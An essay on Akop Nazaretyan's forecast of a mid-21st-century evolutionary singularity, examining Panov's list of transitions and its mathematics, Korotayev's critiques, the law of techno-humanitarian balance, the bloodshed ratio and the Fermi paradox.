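# Akop Nazaretyan's mid-21st-century singularity and the Panov vertical

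## The shrinking intervals from which Nazaretyan started

Akop Nazaretyan was a Moscow psychologist who argued that evolution on Earth is heading for a turning point around the middle of the 21st century. He started from the observation that the great upheavals in the history of life and human society, from the first cells to the computer, seem to follow one another at ever shorter intervals. The intervals shrink so regularly that one can calculate when they would reach zero. Nazaretyan took this pattern from the Australian economist Graeme Snooks and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. He interpreted the calculated date as the point after which civilization would destroy itself, enter a long standstill or move on to a cosmic stage.

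He worked at the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences, where he directed the Eurasian Center for Big History and System Forecasting. He was also a professor at Moscow State University and edited a Russian journal of historical psychology and sociology. *Nazaretyan, Akop P*, his profile on the Sociostudies website, credits him with more than 300 publications. In the notice *Akop Nazaretyan passed away* (2019), the historian David Christian remembered him describing his profession as "spin doctor".

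Nazaretyan had been writing about the cosmic prospects of intelligence since a Russian book of 1991, but his main texts on the singularity come from his last years. A Russian article, *Середина XXI века* (2013) ("The Middle of the 21st Century"), lays out the argument in a few pages. His book *Нелинейное будущее* (2015) ("Nonlinear Future"), then in its third edition, develops it at length. The argument appears in English in *Megahistory and its mysterious singularity* (2015), *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), and *The Polyfurcation Century* (2018).

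Megahistory is the study of cosmic, biological and human history as one continuous process. Nazaretyan (2005) recounts in *Western and Russian Traditions of Big History* that Christian coined the more familiar English name, "big history", and that Russian authors came up with "universal history" and "megahistory" at about the same time. Nazaretyan distinguished megahistory from the narrower subjects of world history, which covers human events since the Palaeolithic, and global history, which covers the whole planet and treats living things and, later, human culture as the forces that reshape it. Megahistory goes back to the Big Bang, and it became possible only when cosmologists gave up the idea of an unchanging universe.

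According to Nazaretyan, evolution slowed down for the first billions of years after the Big Bang, while early stars produced the heavy elements and scattered them through space. About ten billion years ago it began to accelerate, leading toward organic molecules and life. Nazaretyan wanted the longest run of evidence available, from as many disciplines as possible, because he thought forecasts usually go wrong by extending a short recent trend from a single field, such as economics or demography, into the indefinite future.

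### Estimates before Panov

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, credits several earlier scholars with noticing the acceleration over different stretches of time. In 1994 the historian Igor Diakonov observed that the phases of social history had been getting shorter since the Neolithic revolution, the change from foraging to farming. He didn't quantify the shortening, but he saw that it implied a "singularity of history" in the near future. In 1996 the physicist Sergei Kapitza went back further, to the first members of the human line four or five million years ago, and proposed an acceleration factor of between 2.5 and 3.

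Snooks, also in 1996, dealt with the whole history of life. According to his "law of cumulative genetic change", as Nazaretyan summarizes it, each great transformation of life lasts one third as long as the one before it, an acceleration factor of 3. Snooks's explanation was that genetic and technological change both use the outputs of one stage as the inputs of the next, so each stage starts from a richer stock than the last. Panov regards this as a theory that explains why the pace increases, though one cannot deduce the exact figures from it.

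Panov added a single list running from the origin of life to the present, a formula for the whole list, and values with margins of error for the acceleration and the end date. He first presented the work in November 2003 at a seminar of the State Astronomic Institute in Moscow, where, according to Nazaretyan, the participants recognized it as a scientific discovery.

Panov wrote that his result confirmed the earlier calculations. For the human part of the list, this confirmation is weaker than it sounds, because he followed the division into periods that Diakonov and Kapitza had already adopted. Panov also used signs that Nazaretyan had proposed for recognizing a revolution and cited him for several of the historical dates, so the calculation on which Nazaretyan later built was not wholly independent of his own work.

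### Panov's nineteen transitions

The events on the list are phase transitions, planet-wide reorganizations of life or society, which Panov also calls biospheric revolutions. He counts civilization as the latest stage of the biosphere, so he can put the end of the dinosaurs and the steam engine in one series. He concedes that there is no exact method for choosing the events, and he offers the list as a hypothesis for discussion. The dates are also rough, and he writes that any of them could shift by up to 30 per cent in either direction without harming the analysis.

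The nineteen transitions are numbered 0 to 18. The table shows nine of them, and its last column gives the results of the worked example below.

| No. | Transition | Panov's date | Calculated distance from the singularity point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 4 billion years |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis, rise of complex cells | 1.5 billion years ago | 1.5 billion years |
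| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 570 million years ago | 561 million years |
| 4 | End of the dinosaurs, rise of mammals | 66 million years ago | 79 million years |
| 7 | First stone tools | 2–1.5 million years ago | 4.1 million years |
| 12 | Neolithic revolution | 12,000–9,000 years ago | 30,000 years |
| 13 | First states and writing | 4000–3000 BC | 11,400 years |
| 16 | Printing and manufacture | AD 1500 | 600 years |
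| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | 84 years |

The other ten include the rise of the reptiles, the spread of the apes, the culture of the Neanderthals, the age of the first great empires and philosophers around 750 BC, and the age of steam and electricity from 1830. Korotayev (2018) points out in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that a Russian version of the list, also from 2005, has a twentieth entry, the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

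Panov's claim is that these dates form, approximately, a geometric progression:

$$t_n = t^* - \frac{T}{\alpha^n}$$

Here $t_n$ is the date of transition number $n$, and $T$ is the length of the whole period. Each phase is shorter than the one before it by a factor of $\alpha$, the acceleration coefficient. The singularity point $t^*$ is the date to which the series converges. At $n = 0$ the formula puts the first transition $T$ years before $t^*$. Each later step divides the remaining time by $\alpha$, so the dates approach $t^*$ but never pass it.

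To test the claim Panov moved $t_n$ to the other side and took logarithms:

$$\lg(t^* - t_n) = \lg T - n \lg \alpha$$

If the formula holds, a graph of the logarithm of the time remaining until $t^*$ against the number of the transition is a straight line sloping downwards. The slope gives $\alpha$, the height of the line at $n = 0$ gives $T$, and the best value of $t^*$ is the one that makes the points line up most closely. Panov's points lie near such a line. His best fit gives $t^* = 2004 \pm 15$ and $\alpha = 2.67 \pm 0.15$, which is a little below Snooks's value of 3 and within Kapitza's range. He concluded that people now live near the end of a four-billion-year cycle of evolution.

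A worked example illustrates how near the points lie to the line. Panov lets the fit determine $T$, but for illustration one can set it to 4 billion years, his date for the origin of life, and keep his value of 2.67 for $\alpha$. The Cambrian explosion, transition 2, then falls 4 billion ÷ 2.67² years before the singularity point, or about 561 million years, close to the listed 570 million. But the Neolithic revolution, transition 12, falls about 30,000 years before $t^*$, whereas Panov dates it to between 9,000 and 12,000 years ago. Transition 18 falls 84 years before 2004, in 1920, thirty years earlier than the listed date.

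The formula's date for the Neolithic is off by a whole step of the series. Its date for transition 13, the first states, falls within Panov's range for transition 12. A smaller $T$ would improve the recent dates but worsen the early ones. With $T$ at 3 billion years, the formula puts the Neolithic about 23,000 years before $t^*$, still twice as far back as it should be, and the origin of life a billion years too late.

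A logarithmic graph makes misses of this size look small. Its vertical axis runs from 4 billion years down to about 50, nearly eight powers of ten, and equal distances on it stand for equal ratios. An error by a factor of three therefore takes up about half a power of ten, or 6 per cent of the graph's height, whether it amounts to 20,000 years or two billion. The straight line is good evidence that the intervals shrink by a roughly constant factor across this range, but poor evidence that the formula can date any particular event.

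Panov called the formula a description of observed facts, not a theory of evolution, and warned against using it for serious prediction of the far future or the very distant past. Still, his paper is mainly an attempt, offered as a hypothesis, to extend the line back beyond the first cells. This gives five to seven billion years for the chemical evolution that led to life. The Earth is too young for that, so he suggested that the process took place on older planets and that life reached the Earth from elsewhere. Nazaretyan was interested in extending the line into the future.

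### From a progression to a hyperbola

Panov's published graph is a straight line with no upward turn. The vertical appears when one looks at how often transitions happen instead of when they happened.

Suppose that a transition has just taken place and that $x$ years remain until $t^*$. At the next transition the remaining time will be $x/\alpha$. The wait between the two is the difference:

$$x - \frac{x}{\alpha} = x\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

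With $\alpha = 2.67$ this is about $0.63x$. The wait for the next transition is thus always the same share, 63 per cent, of whatever time is left. With 2,000 years to go it lasts about 1,250 years, with 200 years to go about 125, and with 20 years to go between twelve and thirteen. The rate of transitions per year is one divided by the wait, and since the wait is proportional to $t^* - t$, the rate must be proportional to the inverse:

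$$\text{rate} = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

With this way of counting, the constant $C$ is about 1.6. The graph of such a function is a hyperbola. Korotayev, who uses the same equation, points out that when the rate doubles, the speed at which it grows quadruples.

In exponential growth, such as compound interest, a quantity always takes the same time to double, so it gets very large but remains finite on any date. On the hyperbola, the rate doubles whenever half of the remaining time has passed. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many occur before $t^*$. The intervals between transitions also shrink. In the worked example, 84 years remain at transition 18. The next intervals would last about 53, 20, 7 and 3 years, and the infinite series adds up to exactly 84.

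This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point at which the value of a function becomes infinite. No society can go through infinitely many revolutions in the year before such a point, so the pattern has to break before then. Nazaretyan drew that conclusion, writing that evolution on Earth cannot keep following the rule it has followed for four billion years.

The derivation also shows that three of Nazaretyan's descriptions, which can look like separate claims, fit the same progression. He wrote that the intervals between phase transitions had shortened according to a "logarithmic law", that the acceleration was hyperbolic, and that the curve becomes a vertical. The progression is logarithmic because the number of a transition depends on the logarithm of the time remaining until $t^*$, as Panov's straight line shows. It is hyperbolic because the rate of transitions grows as $1/(t^*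 - t)$. The curve becomes a vertical because a hyperbola, when the rate is plotted against the date on ordinary axes, is almost flat for most of its length and climbs almost straight up near $t^*$.

Panov had drawn graphs of the rate for the seminar in 2003. Korotayev notes that the graph for human history appeared in print only later, in Nazaretyan's publications. Its upturned curve suited Nazaretyan's purpose better than the sloping line. He placed the upturn around the middle of the 21st century, decades later than the date Panov had calculated.

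In his English paper, Panov calls the calculation the "Snooks-Panov Algorithm", after the two men who had worked out the factor for the history of life. Nazaretyan kept both names but applied them to the shape of the curve, titling a section of *Нелинейное будущее* "Вертикаль Снукса-Панова", the Snooks–Panov vertical. The vertical is the point where the curve of evolutionary speed turns straight up, as distinct from the "vertical attractor", his term for one of the outcomes that might follow. By 2018 Nazaretyan was giving two labels, "Snooks – Panov's Vertical or Kurzweil's Singularity", the second after the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had published a similar chart in 2005.

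## Why the calculated date is disputed

In 2017 Nazaretyan credited the mid-21st-century date to independent calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers, meaning Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil, and called their result "nearly unanimous". But of the three, only Panov had calculated a date from the curve, and he got 2004.

The objection came from Andrey Korotayev, who worked at the centre for big history that Nazaretyan directed and agrees that evolution on Earth has accelerated along a hyperbola. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev points out that Snooks did not try to calculate a singularity in his 1996 book. Kurzweil charted the shrinking intervals and expected a singularity in 2045, but he made no formal extrapolation. He took the acceleration to be exponential, and an exponential curve never reaches a singularity. Panov did make a formal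 extrapolation, but even the upper limit of his range, 2019, is three decades before 2050.

### The missing calculation

In his 2013 Russian article, Nazaretyan states that extrapolation points to the middle of the century, but he doesn't show the calculation or mention 2004. He refers readers to *Нелинейное будущее* for the graphs and the formal apparatus. He was also more cautious in 2013, writing that the curve "may" become a vertical, but he had dropped the "may" by 2017.

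Kurzweil's 2045 and Korotayev's 2064 are both close to Nazaretyan's mid-21st-century date. Korotayev's 2017 slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, give 2064 for human history alone, starting from the Middle Palaeolithic, the age of the Neanderthals, and 2004 for the whole history of life. Nazaretyan's 2013 article doesn't tie his date to either 2045 or 2064. The 2064 date would have given him little support anyway, because it is calculated from human history alone and his argument depends on a single curve that covers four billion years.

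Other calculated dates vary just as much. Korotayev mentions the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko, who calculated 1981, and the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who got 2005 from figures for world economic output. The American historian Henry Adams attempted a similar calculation in 1909 and got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another.

Korotayev published his criticism in English in 2018. His analysis appeared in Russian the same year in the journal that Nazaretyan edited, so Nazaretyan very probably knew of it. Nazaretyan died in 2019. Korotayev repeats the criticism in a later version of the article, which does not mention a reply.

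### How far the date moves

Panov's formula makes it easy to see how much the end date depends on the choice of events. Let $r$ be the time left after transition $n$. The time left after the previous transition was $r$ plus the interval between the two, and according to the formula it was also $\alpha r$. Setting the two equal and solving for $r$ gives:

$$t^* = t_n + \frac{t_n - t_{n-1}}{\alpha - 1}$$

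Any two neighbouring transitions therefore give an end date once $\alpha$ is fixed. The table is a worked example for the later part of Panov's list, including the collapse of the Communist bloc, which appears in his Russian version. None of its figures come from the participants in the dispute.

| Pair of transitions | End date with α = 2.67 | End date within Panov's margin for α (2.52 to 2.82) | α needed to reach 2050 |
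|---|---|---|---|
| 750 BC and AD 500 | about 1250 | 1190–1320 | 1.81 |
| AD 500 and 1500 | 2099 | 2049–2158 | 2.82 |
| 1500 and 1830 | 2028 | 2011–2047 | 2.50 |
| 1830 and 1950 | 2022 | 2016–2029 | 2.20 |
| 1950 and 1991 | 2016 | 2014–2018 | 1.69 |

In a perfect progression every row would give the same date, but the first pair puts the end of the series in the Middle Ages and the second at the close of the 21st century. The last three rows agree better, but each gives an earlier date than the one before, because the latest intervals on the list (1,000, 330, 120 and 41 years) shrink by an average factor of about 2.9, which is larger than Panov's overall figure. The most recent part of his list thus gives a date in the 2010s. Getting 2050 from 1830 and 1950 would require an $\alpha$ of 2.2, well outside his margin of error.

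Nazaretyan could also have defended his date by using the tolerance in Panov's method. Panov allowed any event on the list to move by 30 per cent of its distance from the present, which hardly affects the straight line on his graph but can move the end date by decades. For the age of steam, which he put at 1830, the tolerance is about 52 years. Pairing 1950 with 1778 instead of 1830 gives 2053, and pairing it with 1882 gives about 1990. The year 1778 is a reasonable date for an industrial revolution, so this one change is enough to reach mid-century. But it also makes the result in the row above far too early, because 1500 and 1778 give a date in the 1940s.

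### Korotayev's two refits

Korotayev also recalculated the date by a different method. He worked out the rate of transitions per year from each interval on the list, and then looked for the end date at which a curve of this form lies closest to the rates:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{C}{(t^* - t)^{\beta}}$$

If the exponent $\beta$ equals 1, the curve is the simple hyperbola that follows from Panov's progression. This method doesn't use the numbering of the transitions, so one unusually long or short interval moves one or two points off the line rather than all the later ones.

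The best fit to Panov's list has $t^* = 2027$ and $\beta = 1.01$, and the curve accounts for 99.91% of the variation (R² = 0.9991). Panov and Korotayev used two respectable methods on the same list and got end dates 23 years apart.

Korotayev then did the same with a list by Theodore Modis, a forecaster working in Geneva, which Kurzweil had reprinted in his 2005 book. The Modis–Kurzweil list has 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The best fit has $t^* = 2029$ and $\beta = 1.003$, with an R² of 0.9989. Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other, and Panov read Modis's article only in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Korotayev found no shared sources in Modis's papers and Panov's Russian one. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis and Panov chose largely different events.

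Korotayev had distrusted both lists and had many complaints about their events and dates. He writes that he began to take them seriously only after seeing how similar the two equations were. If one accepts the Modis–Kurzweil list, the fit does show that its acceleration is hyperbolic and that Kurzweil was wrong to describe it as exponential, since the best exponential curve on Korotayev's slides has an R² of only 0.28.

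However, the near-perfect R² is weaker evidence than it seems. In a footnote to the Russian version of his article, Korotayev (2018) reports an objection by Sergey Tsirel, a Russian scholar who has also built models of historical acceleration. Tsirel argues that an exponent of 1 follows from the way the two series are constructed, and that the equations could not have differed much because the lists share their first point and their last two. He attributes the small difference in $C$ to the different number of events in each list.

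He is right about the construction, at least for any list whose events are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale. The wait until the next transition is part of the time left until $t^*$, so the two quantities are bound to shrink together. If each wait took up a random share of the remaining time, between 30 and 90 per cent, a fit over nearly eight powers of ten would still give an exponent close to 1 and an R² above 0.99. Tsirel's point about the shared ends needs a small correction, since the Modis–Kurzweil list starts with the Milky Way ten billion years ago and Panov's with the first life four billion years ago. The recent ends do nearly match, with 1950 and 1991 in one list and 1950 and 1995 in the other.

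R² is an even weaker guide to the date. It stays at about 0.999 when the curve is refitted to Panov's dates with $t^*$ fixed at either 2004 or 2050. (This too is a worked example, not Korotayev's result.) Moving $t^*$ by 23 years makes no noticeable difference to the time left at the Cambrian explosion and only a small difference at the invention of printing, so the calculated date depends almost entirely on the last few events. Korotayev's method therefore cannot rule out Nazaretyan's mid-century date, but it gives no reason to prefer it.

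The two lists are hardly independent on those last few events. From the beginning of farming onwards, Modis and Panov both list the first states and writing, the age of Buddha and the Greek philosophers, the fall of Rome, printing, the industrial revolution, the mid-20th century and the 1990s. Modis adds only one more, for the physics and electricity of about 1900. Both men followed the periods that historians commonly use. Their disagreement about the age of the apes makes the shared shape of the curve more interesting, but it adds no weight to their agreement on 2027 and 2029.

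Korotayev himself warned against taking such matches too seriously. The world population curve that the physicist Heinz von Foerster fitted in 1960 also ends in 2027, and Korotayev attributed its agreement with Panov's series largely to coincidence. But in *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AI at the human level) by 2027–2029 close to one, on the ground that these dates coincide with the evolutionary singularity. The calculated date of that singularity can shift by decades with the method of fitting, so it can't make the arrival of such AI nearly certain.

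### Choosing the events

All of these calculations take the list of events as given. Panov had called his a hypothesis, but Nazaretyan dropped this caution. In the 2013 article, he wrote that global crises had come as if on a schedule, and he used their strict spacing to argue against outside causes. An asteroid, for example, could not explain why the extinction of the dinosaurs falls where the formula requires. But the formula misses some events by a factor of two or three, so it is not precise enough to support that conclusion.

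Panov drew on Nazaretyan for his criteria for choosing events, and his longer Russian descriptions of those events, which Korotayev reprints, also use Nazaretyan's theory. Panov describes the first empires and the new thinkers of the first millennium BC as responses to a crisis of the "techno-humanitarian balance", Nazaretyan's term for the match between the power of a society's technology and its cultural restraints. He explains the Cold War by a change in the same balance. The resulting curve therefore can't count as independent support for Nazaretyan's account of history.

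The collapse of the Communist bloc is the most doubtful entry. Panov conceded that people by no means always regard the events of 1991 as a revolution, but included them because "purely formal" signs gave them the same status as the other entries. If the formal sign is that 1991 falls in the right place on the curve, the reasoning is circular. The entry matters because Korotayev needs it to calculate the rate for 1950, the point that most affects the end date.

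*Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition* raises the more basic objection that such lists arbitrarily combine dissimilar changes, among them the Cambrian explosion, the appearance of primates and the arrival of electricity. It argues that strict mathematics cannot turn loosely defined events into a strictly defined singularity.

The acceleration may also come from the people who make the lists. The Weber–Fechner law in psychology holds that people perceive a difference in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. They notice an extra ten grams in a letter but not in a suitcase. Similarly, a decade seems long in the history of the last century and negligible in the history of the dinosaurs. Someone who divides the past into portions that feel equally important will tend to divide it at equal ratios, for instance 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago. Those dates already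 form a geometric progression that converges on the year the person made the list. Panov presented his list in November 2003 and calculated a singularity in 2004.

Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, concedes that the effect can produce a hyperbolic series but maintains that real acceleration is the main explanation for both lists. His best evidence comes from the re-analysis, where the rate of transitions in the human part of Panov's list rises almost exactly in step with world population (correlation 0.997). Researchers don't choose population figures by how memorable they are, though the figures for early periods are rough estimates. The correlation is a good reason to believe that human history accelerated, but it doesn't cover the billions of years before humans existed, where the choice of events is still open to the objection.

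### After 2019

The upper end of Panov's range has passed. That alone proves little, because his margin of 15 years describes the uncertainty of the fit, not a period in which a particular event was due.

The years since 1991 allow a fairer test. With Panov's factor, the 41-year interval from 1950 to 1991 should have been followed by intervals of about 15 and then six years, with new transitions in roughly 2006 and 2012. Unless historians come to see revolutions on the scale of farming or the steam engine in those years, the intervals have stopped shrinking at the old rate.

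One can always postpone the calculated date by adding a later event, because the formula places the end of the series after the last transition. A new transition in 2022, for example, would combine with 1991 to give 2041, close to the date Nazaretyan wanted. But the interval from 1991 to 2022 would be 31 years instead of the predicted 15, so the intervals would no longer shrink by the constant factor that justified the extrapolation.

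## What Nazaretyan thought the convergence meant

Nazaretyan drew his first conclusion from the regular spacing of the great crises, not from the date on which the sequence ends. He inferred that the spacing ruled out outside causes, so the crises must have come from within the biosphere and, later, from within society.

### Crises from within

He proposed a mechanism called "delayed dysfunction". A living system keeps itself going by drawing on its surroundings, which changes them. The side effects build up until the methods that once sustained the system begin to destroy it. The system then breaks down, stalls, or reorganizes into a more complex form.

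Nazaretyan (2009), in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, applies this to the crisis before farming. Late Ice Age hunters had pit traps, spear-throwers and bows, and their numbers grew to between four and seven million. Each forager needed 10 to 20 square kilometres, so the land could not feed many more. The hunters killed far more than they could eat, up to 90 per cent of the big animals disappeared, and the human population of the middle latitudes fell to a fraction of its former size. Some groups then turned to farming, which supported many more people on the same land until it too reached its limits.

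The extinction of the dinosaurs, also on Panov's list, does not fit this account, because the dinosaurs did not cause it. About 66 million years ago an asteroid some ten kilometres across struck what is now Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. Geologists find its debris around the world in the layer where the dinosaurs vanish from the fossil record. Scientists still debate how much huge volcanic eruptions in India contributed to the extinction.

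The schedule is also too loose to rule out a chance impact. Panov's tolerance of 30 per cent gives this event a window of about 40 million years. Asteroids of that size are commonly estimated to hit the Earth once in a hundred million years. At that rate, one would land in such a window by chance about a third of the time.

The regularity of the series is evidence about what caused the transitions overall, not about what caused each one. If outside shocks had arrived at a steady rate and caused every transition, the intervals would not have shrunk. So if the acceleration is real, and not a product of how people divide up the past, something in life and society must have driven most of it, though an asteroid could still have caused one of the nineteen transitions.

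Nazaretyan could also have treated outside shocks as triggers that cause a crisis only when a system is already vulnerable. That works for droughts and ordinary eruptions, which are frequent enough that one will soon hit any vulnerable system, but not for an event that happens once in a hundred million years. Finding the cause of a particular crisis requires studying that crisis, as he did when he pointed out that the extinct Ice Age animals had already survived twenty cycles of climate change.

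### Three ways past the singularity point

Since evolution could not reach infinite speed, Nazaretyan expected this acceleration to end in a transition comparable to the origin of life. In 2013 he added that complexity had grown spontaneously since the Big Bang, and that from now on it could grow only if minds steered it.

If one accepts Panov's list, the curve implies only that the pattern must end, which could mean just that the intervals stop shrinking. Nazaretyan took his range of outcomes from synergetics, the name used in Russia and Germany for the theory of self-organizing systems. In his version, a crisis is a polyfurcation, from which a system can move towards any of several attractors. He held that every earlier crisis could have ended in collapse or standstill, and that people exist because each one on Earth led to greater complexity instead.

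The simple attractor is collapse, in which society breaks down, then the biosphere, and the Earth becomes as lifeless as the Moon or Mars. Possible causes include wars fought with cheap new weapons, ecological disaster and biological degeneration. By 2018 Nazaretyan thought the process could take anywhere from several days to millennia. He expected it to begin with a slide back to medieval conditions and then further, which most people would hardly notice.

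The horizontal attractor is a standstill. In 2013 Nazaretyan could describe it only as some unknown way of preserving society at its peak, and he compared it to the "bright communist tomorrow" of Soviet promises. Five years later he described it more specifically, with people moving the core of their activity into virtual reality. This could last a long time, but he believed that such a civilization would eventually run down, so on his account the standstill would only postpone collapse.

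The vertical attractor is a cosmic stage in which intelligence begins to control matter and energy far beyond the Earth. Nazaretyan did not consider this idyllic. Minds would have to change radically, perhaps by merging with machines, and he expected the history of "biological" humans to end in the 21st century whichever way events went.

One of his reasons was that harmful mutations accumulate because medicine keeps alive people whom natural selection would once have eliminated. In 2017 Nazaretyan wrote that, by linear extrapolation, this trend could irreversibly damage human brains around the middle of the century, and a year later he used it to support the date of the singularity. But he also blamed most failed forecasts on linear extrapolation from a single field, which is the method he used here.

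He dismissed the idea that artificial intelligence would be hostile to its makers. He argued in 2013 that human thought is already artificial, because language and culture shape even simple sensations. He also thought that intelligence and morality had developed together, because clever societies that lacked restraint had destroyed themselves, and that a machine mind with great power and little self-control would not survive either. This is less reassuring than he supposed, because such selection acts only after the damage is done. By his own account, many societies ruined their surroundings before they disappeared, and a machine that was bound to fail eventually could ruin humanity first.

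### Power and restraint

Nazaretyan believed the outcome depends on whether a civilization's self-control keeps up with its power. He traced the problem back to the first stone tools. Animals with dangerous natural weapons generally have strong instincts against killing their own kind. Human ancestors were weakly armed and had weaker inhibitions, and then the stone chopper made it easy to crush a skull. He supposed that most toolmaking groups wiped themselves out. In the survivors, an irrational fear of the dead and their revenge replaced instinct as the restraint on killing.

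He generalized this into the law of techno-humanitarian balance: the more powerful a society's tools and weapons, the more advanced the restraints it needs to survive. As a formula:

$$S_i = \frac{f_1(R)}{f_2(T)}$$

Here $S_i$ is internal sustainability, the ability of a society to avoid disasters of its own making. $R$ is the quality of its cultural regulation, $T$ is its technological power, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are functions he left unspecified. If $T$ rises and $R$ stays the same, $S_i$ falls. If $R$ far exceeds $T$, the society is stable to the point of stagnation, and his textbook example was Confucian China. External sustainability, the ability to withstand droughts, invasions and other outside shocks, rises with $T$. A technically advanced society is therefore safer from nature but more exposed to its own mass moods and its leaders' mistakes.

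His most vivid illustration is a Khmer mountain tribe that obtained American carbines during the Vietnam War. According to Nazaretyan, the hunters exterminated the game and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains. He admitted that the case was unusual, because the weapons came from outside and the tribe had skipped several stages of history. When a society develops its own technology, the gap opens slowly and the effects may take centuries to appear.

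New power brings success, and success makes people feel that anything is permitted and want "small victorious wars". Nazaretyan cited experiments by the Russian psychologist Viktor Petrenko in which strong emotion simplified people's picture of the world. Leaders and crowds in this mood make cruder decisions, so $R$ falls just when $T$ is rising. He saw an example in August 1914, when photographers in several European capitals photographed people celebrating in the streets at the outbreak of war.

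The equation's weak point is $R$. In 2009 Nazaretyan conceded that the law's universality was hypothetical and that researchers still had to work out how to measure its terms. He proposed that $R$ had at least three components: the complexity of social organization, of the information in a culture, and of an average person's thinking. When he printed the equation again in 2017, he still offered no way of measuring them.

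Without an independent measure of restraint, one can only infer it from whether a society survived. Any collapse would then be taken as evidence of too little restraint, so no case could count against the law. A real test would first score many societies on the three components and then check which had collapsed. Even then, the scores might not measure restraint, since a complex organization can carry out a massacre more efficiently than a simple one.

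None of this depends on Panov's curve, which plots how often transitions happen and doesn't measure technology or restraint. The balance could be a sound law even if the curve's singularity point were an artefact, and vice versa.

### The bloodshed ratio

Nazaretyan's main evidence for the balance is a decline in violence. Weapons have become more powerful and people live closer together, which ought to mean more killing. If the share of people who die by violence has nevertheless fallen, he reasoned, culture must have compensated. He measured this share with the "bloodshed ratio", the number of killings in a period divided by the population. For a whole century he added up the populations at its beginning, middle and end:

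$$BR = \frac{\text{deaths in war} + \text{deaths from repression} + \text{everyday killings}}{p_1 + p_2 + p_3}$$

For the 20th century the denominator is 10.1 billion. Nazaretyan estimated 100 to 120 million deaths in war, about 1 per cent of that, and put the total for war, repression and everyday violence at up to 4 or 5 per cent. These figures do not quite agree with his statement that the three had killed roughly equal numbers, which would make the total between 3 and 3.6 per cent.

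The war figures show no clear decline over the last two centuries, because the direction of the trend depends on the death toll in China. For the 19th century Nazaretyan counted 35 million war deaths in a population of 3 billion, or 1.2 per cent. Standard estimates of world population in 1800, 1850 and 1900 add up to about 3.9 billion, which lowers the share to 0.9 per cent, slightly below the 20th century's. But in 2017 he cited Chinese historians who put the deaths in the Opium Wars and the Taiping rebellion alone at 60 to 100 million. Those deaths would raise the 19th century's share to at least 1.5 per cent, above the 20th century's.

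Nazaretyan acknowledged that contradictory data made the comparison difficult, and wrote that the decline in violence was clearer outside war. For early societies he relied on anthropologists such as Jared Diamond, who reported that murder was a leading cause of death in bands and tribes. Other scholars say there is almost no evidence of war among nomadic hunter-gatherers, and that large-scale killing came with states. If they are right, violence rose before it fell, and the decline does not go back to the first tools.

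The best-known defence of the view that violence has declined is *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) by the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Nazaretyan cited in support. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk and probability, answered that the "long peace" since 1945 is a statistical illusion. A few enormous wars account for most war deaths, so several quiet decades should occur from time to time even if the danger has not changed. Pinker replied that he had described a past decline without promising that it would last. Nazaretyan cited Taleb's paper in 2018 but did not answer its argument.

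Taleb's objection weakens Nazaretyan's argument more than Pinker's. Pinker can point to falling murder rates, which are based on numbers large and steady enough to show a trend. Nazaretyan needed the bloodshed ratio to show that civilization can control its most destructive weapons, and an average over ordinary years is weak evidence of that. A world with few murders and thousands of nuclear warheads could have a very low ratio until the day of a nuclear war.

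He relied on such an average when he called the years 2000 to 2010 a record for nonviolence. Violence killed about 500,000 people a year in that decade, fewer than suicide did. In a population of nearly seven billion, that is about seven in every 100,000. But the comparison with the twentieth century is unfair, because that century included two world wars and the decade had none.

Later figures are mixed. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) found that homicides were declining in most parts of the world, while state violence against citizens and killings by gangs and cartels were rising. *A decline of violence?*, a web page that compares Pinker's graphs with data from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports that battle deaths fell until 2005 and have risen since.

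Even a well-established decline in violence would not prove the law of balance, because the decline could be explained without selection among societies. The sociologist Norbert Elias, whom Nazaretyan credited with first demonstrating the trend in figures, explained it largely by the growth of states that took the use of force out of private hands.

### The silent cosmos

Nazaretyan extended the balance to other planets. He started from the systems-theory principle that everything possible happens somewhere. If every crisis on Earth could have gone wrong, then on most planets with life some crisis did go wrong, and very few got as far as Earth has. Among technologically advanced civilizations, only those whose restraint keeps pace with their power can reach the cosmic stage. He called this a universal natural selection of planetary civilizations. It works more like a filter than like Darwinian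 natural selection, since the successful civilizations need not have descendants that inherit their restraint.

The idea comes from Nazaretyan's 1991 book, twelve years before Panov presented the calculation. It therefore cannot have come from the curve, which only added a deadline.

Nazaretyan used the filter to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations (the Fermi paradox). He was convinced that the laws of physics set no limit to what intelligence can do. He argued that engineers had often solved seemingly impossible problems by finding a wider model in which they could control a quantity once treated as fixed. But if physics allows minds to transform the cosmos, some should have done so by now. He suspected that the obstacle was psychological, and that the laws of psychology might be stricter than those of physics. He described a pessimistic version in which no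 civilization ever learns enough self-control, and a hopeful one in which very few do, perhaps only one.

Self-destruction would explain the silence, but so would many other things. Nazaretyan held that very few planets reach the Earth's level, and if they are rare enough, that alone would explain it. His confidence about physics is also doubtful. Engineers have got round many supposed limits, but they may not be able to get round all of them, and the speed of light alone might keep civilizations from detecting each other.

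### Minds that need enemies

The psychological limit Nazaretyan feared most was the need for an enemy. Tribes, nations, religions and classes have kept the peace among their members by directing aggression at outsiders, and this struggle has given people's lives meaning. This is another example of delayed dysfunction. Directing aggression at outsiders reduced violence while weapons were weak enough for groups to survive their wars, but it became suicidal once weapons were too powerful for that.

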